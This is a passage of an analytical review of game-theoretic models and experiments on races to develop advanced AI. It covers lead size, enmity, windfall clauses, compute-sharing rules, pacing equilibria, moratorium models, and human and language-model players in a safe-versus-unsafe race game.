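
Within the model, advocates of a secure lead are right that a larger lead (Δ) increases safety, and critics of racing are right that greater enmity (e) reduces it, but a single policy may change both. Suppose a country uses export controls to raise its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, and the controls convince its rival that losing would be a catastrophe, which raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The safety level remains 0.4 and the risk of disaster remains 60 percent.

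In the derivation, e is how much the runner-up fears losing, so how careful the leader can be depends on its rival's fear. In the model, the offer Aschenbrenner wants America to make to China would make the race safer only if China believed the offer during the race.

Bova and colleagues use the same model to study a windfall clause, a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away a share τ, and the firms consider those donations d times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). For example, if firms with an enmity of 0.5 pledge half of the prize and d is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to about 0.28. A leader that is 0.2 ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4, which cuts the risk of disaster from 60 to 28 percent. However, the winner might not pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with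 such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Between states, there may be no court to enforce the promise.

The model also assumes that a leader gains nothing by finishing earlier than it has to, so the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions. The formula therefore gives the most safety that a lead allows, and a real leader may choose less.

Another assumption concerns how much speed a team gains by skimping on precautions. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than precautions, so being careful barely lowers a team's chance of winning. When μ is close to zero, skimping on precautions decides who wins, so teams take none. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks, but nobody has measured μ for real AI development.

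### Why racing laboratories go too fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the problem. It models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The disaster in the model is an accident (a catastrophic failure or a loss of control) rather than misuse, and it destroys what every laboratory has at stake.

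Using a powerful model adds risk every month, and so does training a stronger one that nobody yet understands, at the time it is trained. Safety research reduces both dangers. In Gan's baseline, a year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slower laboratories therefore know more about safety when they reach each stage, but they also spend more months exposed to risk from their existing models. If safety research taught them nothing, slowing down would only add to that exposure.

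Gan compares racing with a common rule that fixes the share of computing power every laboratory spends on making models more capable. The share is chosen to maximise the laboratories' combined payoff. When laboratories in the model race, they spend 50 percent and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

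That rule nearly halts capability research, allowing it only 0.06 percent of computing power. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the best result is 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. This is probably closer to what a government could achieve, and it is still a large improvement.

To explain the gap, Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. (Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet.) Under the common rule, the answer is 0.25 percent, which compensates the laboratories for waiting a month for their reward. A racing laboratory demands about 8.3 percent, for three reasons:

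- It also wants 0.25 percent for waiting.
- It wants another 0.5 percent because of the hazard externality. An externality is a cost of one actor's choice that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. Here, a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys all three, but each laboratory counts only its own loss.
- It wants 7.5 percent because of the contest for a commercial prize. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, instead of one in three. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, because one of the three will win anyway.

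The total is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, π = 0.5 and κ = 7.5 percent, the total is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent.

Gan then removes the contest and the externality separately. Removing the contest resembles asking the same laboratories, with the same technology, to stop competing for the lead and accept a share. The 37-month figure in the table below comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

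| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the damage it might do gives three times as much weight, relative to that damage, to everything it gains from speed, including its chance of the prize.

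In the model, rivalry for the lead and indifference to other people's losses together cause most of the danger, so rivalry alone does not account for 91 percent of it. Laboratories with no prize to chase would still go somewhat faster than they would under a common rule.

### Restraint by one laboratory

In Gan's model, a single cautious laboratory achieves little, because its two rivals still run dangerous projects and compete with each other. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three.

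Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves the risk high. When every laboratory in Gan's model must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the laboratories respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls to about 54 percent, but adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

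The extra safety work lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. But a laboratory's systems don't necessarily become safer as fast as its safety budget grows.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds that laboratories would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. They would then share one frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

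Publication also removes the hazard externality. A laboratory that works in secret keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the hazard. If it publishes, the other two laboratories speed up as well, so it gets only a third of the benefit too. It then weighs benefit against hazard as the whole industry would. Complete publication lowers capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, compared with 0.33 percent when only the contest is removed.

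This argument for openness is surprising because people usually expect sharing to speed up research. It depends on publication being complete and immediate. Gan points out that a delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, and that private research outside the shared frontier restores the reason to hurry. Publishing the weights of last year's AI system while keeping this year's methods secret would therefore not have the effect Gan describes. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too.

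### Whether more competitors make a race worse

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually raises the risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. When every team's capability is known, the average lead is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. With μ = 1, the lead averages 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

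They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while hurrying to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a catastrophe that would harm every competitor equally can stop influencing their decisions, leaving only the fear of coming second.

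The critical number also affects policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. When the number of firms is above the critical number, it makes AGI more dangerous. Government restrictions on chips could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in one with many.

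*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the same three authors, had reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier about how the number of competitors affects safety. In its model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology that causes a catastrophe if anyone passes an unknown threshold. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. Two players are more dangerous than one, but under mild conditions, adding more players makes everyone more careful. This is because loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to bring victory when there are many rivals, while a player who triggers a catastrophe still dies.

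The table gives the risk of disaster in each model. The figures for Armstrong and colleagues and for Polborn come from applying their formulas to illustrative values, so only the direction of change along each row is informative.

| | Two competitors | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known (e = 1, μ = 1) | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, each team knows only its own capability (e = 0.5, μ = 5) | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
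| Gan, baseline | 53% | 75% | 81% |
| Polborn, victory worth a tenth of what catastrophe costs, small advantages nearly decisive | 42% | 39% | 32% |

The values in the second row fall because only weak teams take risks when teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In Polborn's row, the players fear catastrophe ten times as much as they value victory, but when there are two of them they still accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe.

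Much of the disagreement between Gan and Polborn depends on whether each additional laboratory adds a danger of its own. In Polborn's model, only the most reckless player affects the risk, so a fifth player who is no more reckless than the other four adds no risk. When Gan assumes that every laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, each laboratory may still slow down as others enter, as in Polborn's model, but the total risk rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five. Polborn's model is the better guide if the main danger is a capability threshold that is the same for all laboratories, but having fewer laboratories is safer if accidents come from each laboratory's separate mistakes.

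The number of competitors also affects whether restraint spreads. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds, however, that when N laboratories are level and one slows a little, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory has at stake without it. That multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 15 for five. A cautious laboratory with one rival can therefore expect that rival to slow at least a little, while one with four rivals may find that they speed up.

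These results give some support to merging projects, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend in most situations. But a merger that leaves only one developer also creates the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear, and none of these calculations of disaster risk accounts for that danger.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed if laboratories raced this fast, but it cannot show that a prize makes real laboratories do so.

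The conclusions depend on the assumed risk. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a common rule cuts that chance to about 4 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average instead of 65. If the assumed chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make laboratories go faster than the race assumes.

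Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which is below that limit. Gan replies that the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, so its risk should be higher than a general estimate. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much higher. The direction of the results is more robust than their size. For example, when Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months, the common rule still cuts the risk from 75 to about 4 percent.

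The model also includes danger only during the takeoff period, and so assumes that a laboratory that gets through it is safe afterwards. It measures success by the laboratories' own payoffs, which leaves out what patients and customers lose by waiting years for better AI and what everyone outside the laboratories loses in a catastrophe. Including the first loss would favour a faster pace, and including the second would favour a slower one.

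### A common disaster is different from misuse

In these models, the competitors' own technology causes a disaster that usually harms all of them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that only the risk-takers lose their gains. In its short race, if ignoring safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, rivalry leads them to take risks against the common interest when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range they choose safety on their own, and below it the group does better without precautions. Like the other models, this one does not include a criminal or terrorist who decides whether to attack.

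*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is a partial exception. Root models the United States and China, and includes misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology among the cumulative risks that could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on non-proliferation. However, Root treats misuse as a danger the two states share and does not model how their rivalry helps a particular attacker.

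In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, 1 − s could be reinterpreted as the chance that a terrorist exploits the winner's poor safeguards. This fits an engineered pandemic fairly well, because it would harm the developers too, but it fits fraud or an attack on a hospital's computers badly, because the developer may keep its profits while the victims suffer. A developer in that position has little reason to be careful even without a rival, so we can't use the models to estimate how much rivalry adds to the risk. Attackers could also use the third-best system if it is good enough, but in the model the losing teams do no harm. Complete publication, which makes the laboratories in Gan's model slow down, would give criminals the same findings at the same time.

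In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a project succeeds if its AI works perfectly, even if the winner is a tyrant who misuses it. The tyranny only lowers the losers' payoff, through e. Because a higher e makes the leader cut its precautions, fear of what the winner might do makes accidents more likely in the model.

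## Models of when rivals hold back

Competitors who would all suffer in the same disaster may each want to stop if the others do too. In Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and use game theory to explain why firms that agree about the danger might still fail to stop.

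### How a shared danger changes the game

The first two rows below show the scores in the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. The last two add the danger that racing by either side creates for both, which lowers each side's score by 2 points on average unless both hold back.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No shared danger: hold back | 3 | 0 |
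| No shared danger: race | 4 | 2 |
| Shared danger: hold back | 3 | −2 |
| Shared danger: race | 2 | 0 |

Without the danger, racing scores higher whatever the rival does. With it, a state should hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2) and race if its rival races (0 against −2). Holding back together and racing together are both equilibria, so the states have a coordination problem, like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. With these scores, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If the danger lowers the score by 9 points instead of 2, that threshold falls to 20 percent.

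The right-hand column explains much of the disagreement among economists. In Dziuda's model, a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part. A state whose rival is already racing is in the same position, so a greater danger gives it no reason to hold back alone. It would have a reason only if its own restraint made the disaster less likely even while its rival raced.

Only harm to the competitors themselves changes their scores in these models, so a shared danger gives them a reason to cooperate to prevent ruinous accidents but not most misuse.

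### Pacing along a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any moment, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the highest capability people can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Pacing means keeping the most capable AI at the threshold, so it also advances at speed g.

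A disaster can happen only when at least one firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or grows as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because the existing AI remains dangerous until safety research catches up. A firm earns exp(αA − βB) a year, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's, so its profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

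In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. Per unit of current profit, the two courses are worth:

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the extra speed of a race multiplied by what joint progress adds to profits. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, the firms do better by pacing when the hazard λ is above 0.02, or roughly a 2 percent chance of disaster a year. Below that, two firms that could sign a binding contract would still choose to race, even though racing forever makes a disaster certain eventually. The model leaves out losses to people outside the firms, and counting them would make the firms more cautious.

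That calculation compares what the firms get if they act together. Fudenberg and Koh also derive two equilibrium cutoffs for firms that each decide alone. Pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same number as before. Deciding alone doesn't raise the cutoff, because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond, so neither can build a lead by cheating.

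Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard λ exceeds a different cutoff, (1 − g)α. This cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so it slows only if the hazard is larger. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, the two cutoffs are 0.02 and 0.05.

| Hazard above the threshold | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Which courses are equilibria |
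|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Below 18% | Racing only |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 18% to 39% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.05 | Above 39% | Pacing only |

(When the hazard grows with the gap, the calculation uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

In the middle range both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm slightly ahead of its rival slows down to let the rival catch up. If both then pace, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival keeps racing, the firm ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it is widest when rivals do each other the most harm.

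In the model's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or pauses while the follower races to catch up, and the two pace together once they are level. A company or state that insists on a lasting lead could not accept this, even if it preferred pacing to a race between equals. Aschenbrenner's strategy, in which the leader slows down but stays ahead, needs some other way to restrain the follower.

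The firms also have to start waiting before safety falls too far behind, because while they wait they give up growth and the danger continues. With a hazard of 0.03 and a discount rate of 0.1, the formulas imply that two level firms above the threshold will wait if safety can catch up within about 2.6 years and keep racing if it would take longer.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.008 and 0.02, and a hazard of 0.03 moves from the middle range to the range where only pacing is an equilibrium. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because the gap then opens slowly and the danger stays small for a long time.

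### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. In the model, the danger comes from developing more powerful AI, not from owning it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If the firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, then in every equilibrium they stop by the point where the danger of going further outweighs what a firm would gain by advancing after its rival had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. Because stopping is permanent, the rival also needn't fear that the firm will start again.

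Firms may keep racing if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. After one firm stops, its rival keeps advancing until it finds out, so the first firm loses profits and both remain in danger. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In the paper's numerical example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, although racing firms would expect a disaster after only one. Stopping first is attractive even with delays almost that long because permanent safety is worth 8.5 times as much as racing until disaster. Slow detection alone is therefore a fairly weak obstacle to stopping in this example.

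Distrust of the rival is a greater obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be facing a "crazy" rival that will never stop. If firms think this likely enough, they won't stop, and every equilibrium ends in disaster even when both firms are rational. If they trust each other somewhat more, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With still more trust, firms become willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls rapidly.

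Faster news can first hurt and then help. Suppose that each firm in the example thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational:

- If news takes 3 units of time on average, the firms can agree to stop on the same date and keep the agreement.
- If it takes 1 unit, the agreement fails, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Every equilibrium is then an endless race.
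- If it takes less than about 0.56 units, a rational rival would follow so quickly that a firm is willing to stop first.

In this example, the harmful middle case, where faster news makes disaster certain, occurs only if each firm thinks its rival is about 12 percent likely or less to be rational. The percentages depend on the assumed profits and hazard, but in general, when rivals think each other almost unstoppable, a small improvement in monitoring may be worse than none. A government that vows never to slow down makes itself look almost unstoppable, whether or not it would keep that vow.

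Two of the assumptions make stopping easier than it might be in practice. If AI systems remain dangerous after development ends, firms respond to how fast the danger grows, not to how large it already is. Firms that already face a severe risk have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer. If firms can restart, they are no longer guaranteed to stop by a definite point, although the threat of resuming the race may also help restrain both. A laboratory can resume a paused project, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is more realistic on this point.

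### Knowing how far a rival has got

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and widely varying capabilities (μ = 5), the risk of disaster rises from 3 percent when each knows only its own capability to about 10 percent when both capabilities are public. A strong team that would otherwise take full precautions cuts back on them if it learns that its rival is close behind.

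The same model can produce the opposite result. When capabilities vary little (μ = 0.5), the risk is 78 percent if they are private and 67 percent if they are public. With so little variation, no team can assume it is comfortably ahead, so each cuts its precautions heavily. Learning the true gap lets some leaders be more careful.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the same two effects among states racing to introduce a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. On balance, public information makes the race less risky than private information does, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as a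 race can be, because the team with the highest score always wins, and this helps to explain why they warn more strongly about information.

Both models concern what rivals know about each other's strength when they choose their precautions. Rivals who can watch each other over time also learn whether the other side is keeping to a slower pace, and can respond if it isn't. To show why this matters, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm hides a new AI model for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm could then race in secret and have a lasting lead by the time its rival noticed.

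With the profit and discount rates used above, their formulas imply that pacing is possible with a delay of up to about 4.8 years if the hazard is 0.03, but only up to about ten months if it is 0.022. Pacing is possible with any delay if the hazard is above 0.05, and impossible however open the firms are if it is below 0.02. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal work. The evaluators would also learn how capable each firm's systems are, and sharing this with its rival might encourage a close race even while exposing cheating.

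A state's behavior when it is behind also depends on how hostile the rivalry is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can learn to reduce a technology's risks by waiting before they deploy it. In this model, a state uses the risky technology while still behind only if it is both very hostile and quite capable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the runner-up is always ready to undercut the leader if the leader is too careful. The runner-up chooses its precautions only once, so it gains nothing from waiting to learn more.

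A leader may also be able to persuade a laggard to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority has to enforce the pact, since each side gains by keeping it. But when being first brings large rewards, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

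*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic about openness near the end of a race. If monitoring confirms that a rival is years from success, the leader has time to be careful. But if monitoring shows a laggard that the leader is about to succeed, the laggard may deploy an unsafe system first because it expects to lose everything otherwise.

### Whether a greater danger deters anyone

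The pessimism comes from the paper's account of the decision to deploy. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets an AI that works and is worth V, of which the other state receives a share S. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster that costs each state D. The two states can expect:

first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state wants to go first when V > I / ((1 − 2S)π), because its payoff from doing so is then the higher of the two. D appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision.

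With I = 10, π = 0.9, S = 0 and D = 1,000, each state wants to deploy first once the AI is worth about 11, even though deploying has a negative expected value until the AI is worth about 122. Doubling D raises the second threshold to about 233 but doesn't change the first. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state that thinks its safety work is better than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, because it believes that going first makes a disaster less likely, and a larger D strengthens that reason.

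Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. The chance of losing control is 15 percent for a winner that raced and zero for one that paused.

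For two evenly matched states with W at 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, the model's formulas give three ranges of C. If C is below about 1.6, meaning that losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it is an equilibrium for both to race and also for both to pause. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

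The two papers differ because they allow different alternatives to racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, if a state waits, its rival deploys with the same risk of disaster (the right-hand column of the payoff table). The calculation leaves out the possibility that both wait. Roussel and colleagues include it, and in their model a state can also reduce the danger alone. If it pauses while an evenly matched rival races, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its victory would be safe, so the risk of disaster falls from 15 to about 12 percent. When C is large enough, that small reduction is worth the greater risk of losing.

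The two models therefore make different predictions about a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. A more frightening estimate of D changes nothing if each state believes that its rival is about to deploy and can't be stopped, but it could make a moratorium possible if both can still choose to pause. The second case fits governments that are still negotiating, but would no longer fit if one came close to success and the other knew it.

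Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the Biden administration's executive order on AI. These examples are weak evidence about the current American government, which has repeatedly put winning first. The paper is also less independent than it might seem. One of its authors, Leonard Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, and two others are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence that the paper defends as feasible.

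Their model also shows how a lead can make agreement harder. Suppose that C is 2. Two evenly matched states could both pause, with no risk of disaster, or both race, with a 15 percent risk. If one state leads by enough to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause even if its rival races. The rival then races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The resulting risk of disaster is about 6 percent, lower than if both raced but higher than if both paused. This assumes that the race ends when one state succeeds. The risk would be higher if the loser went on to build its own superintelligence.

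Both papers find that rivals have less reason to race when losing would hurt them less. Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the value of C at which evenly matched states can agree to pause, from about 1.6 to 0.8. In the example from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, giving the second state 30 percent of the prize raises the value at which states rush to deploy from 11 to 28. Delaying deployment until it benefits the two states together would require giving the second state about 48 percent.

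## Experiments, simulation games and expert surveys

The models in the last two sections calculate what competitors would do if they understood the game and cared only about their payoffs. To see how people actually behave, researchers have run small races with volunteers, and recently with language models. Others have asked experts what they expect from the real race.

### A two-player race for money

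In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, the players simultaneously choose either Safe development, which moves their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. They then see each other's choice. A race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

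Unsafe development also pays more in every round, whatever the rival does:

| Units earned per round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in it. Losers face no setback. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. At 60 percent, a winner who played Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

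These rules strongly reward small risks. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 units, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest lead decides the race. But a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game contains no shared disaster. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

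Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they played.

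The researchers then added the 10 percent group, which played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate is significantly higher than in the other two groups. However, the new participants played later, and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics.

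### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns they had not preregistered in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In the fullest regression, for a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level in the race, an Unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If such a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe choice by the rival, the chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe one.

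The effect is smaller in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may come from lasting differences between cautious and reckless pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the coefficients as causal, because a rival's last choice depends on everything both players did earlier.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). The p-value rises to 0.113 if the regression omits players' first-round behavior. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

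If people copy their rivals, restraint can spread in the same way as recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium depends on a similar response, in which each firm holds back as long as it can see the other doing so.

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant faced the same competition, with one rival and the chance of a winner-takes-all prize. Many may have played Unsafe simply because it earned more in each round. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to give some participants the same choices without a rival, or share the prize equally regardless of how the race ended. Fernández Domingos and Han list the fixed competition among their study's limitations, yet they still conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, a recommendation that may be sound but that their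 experiment did not test.

Some older experiments come closer to testing whether competition encourages risk-taking because they varied the contest itself. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise research on tournaments and report that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when more of the reward goes to the winner. The results also depend on the rules, gender and whether someone won or lost earlier contests. This supports the idea that high stakes for coming first encourage risk-taking. But gambling with one's own prize differs from skipping a safety test when other people would suffer if the product failed.

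### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds, averaged over the three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
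| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human average, but it played differently. The rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it barely helped predict what GPT-5.4-nano did. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most of the models did.

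A language model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues therefore tested comprehension with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it reconstructed the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. A plausible sequence of moves can therefore be misleading, though the audit does not show whether the seven models understood the game better.

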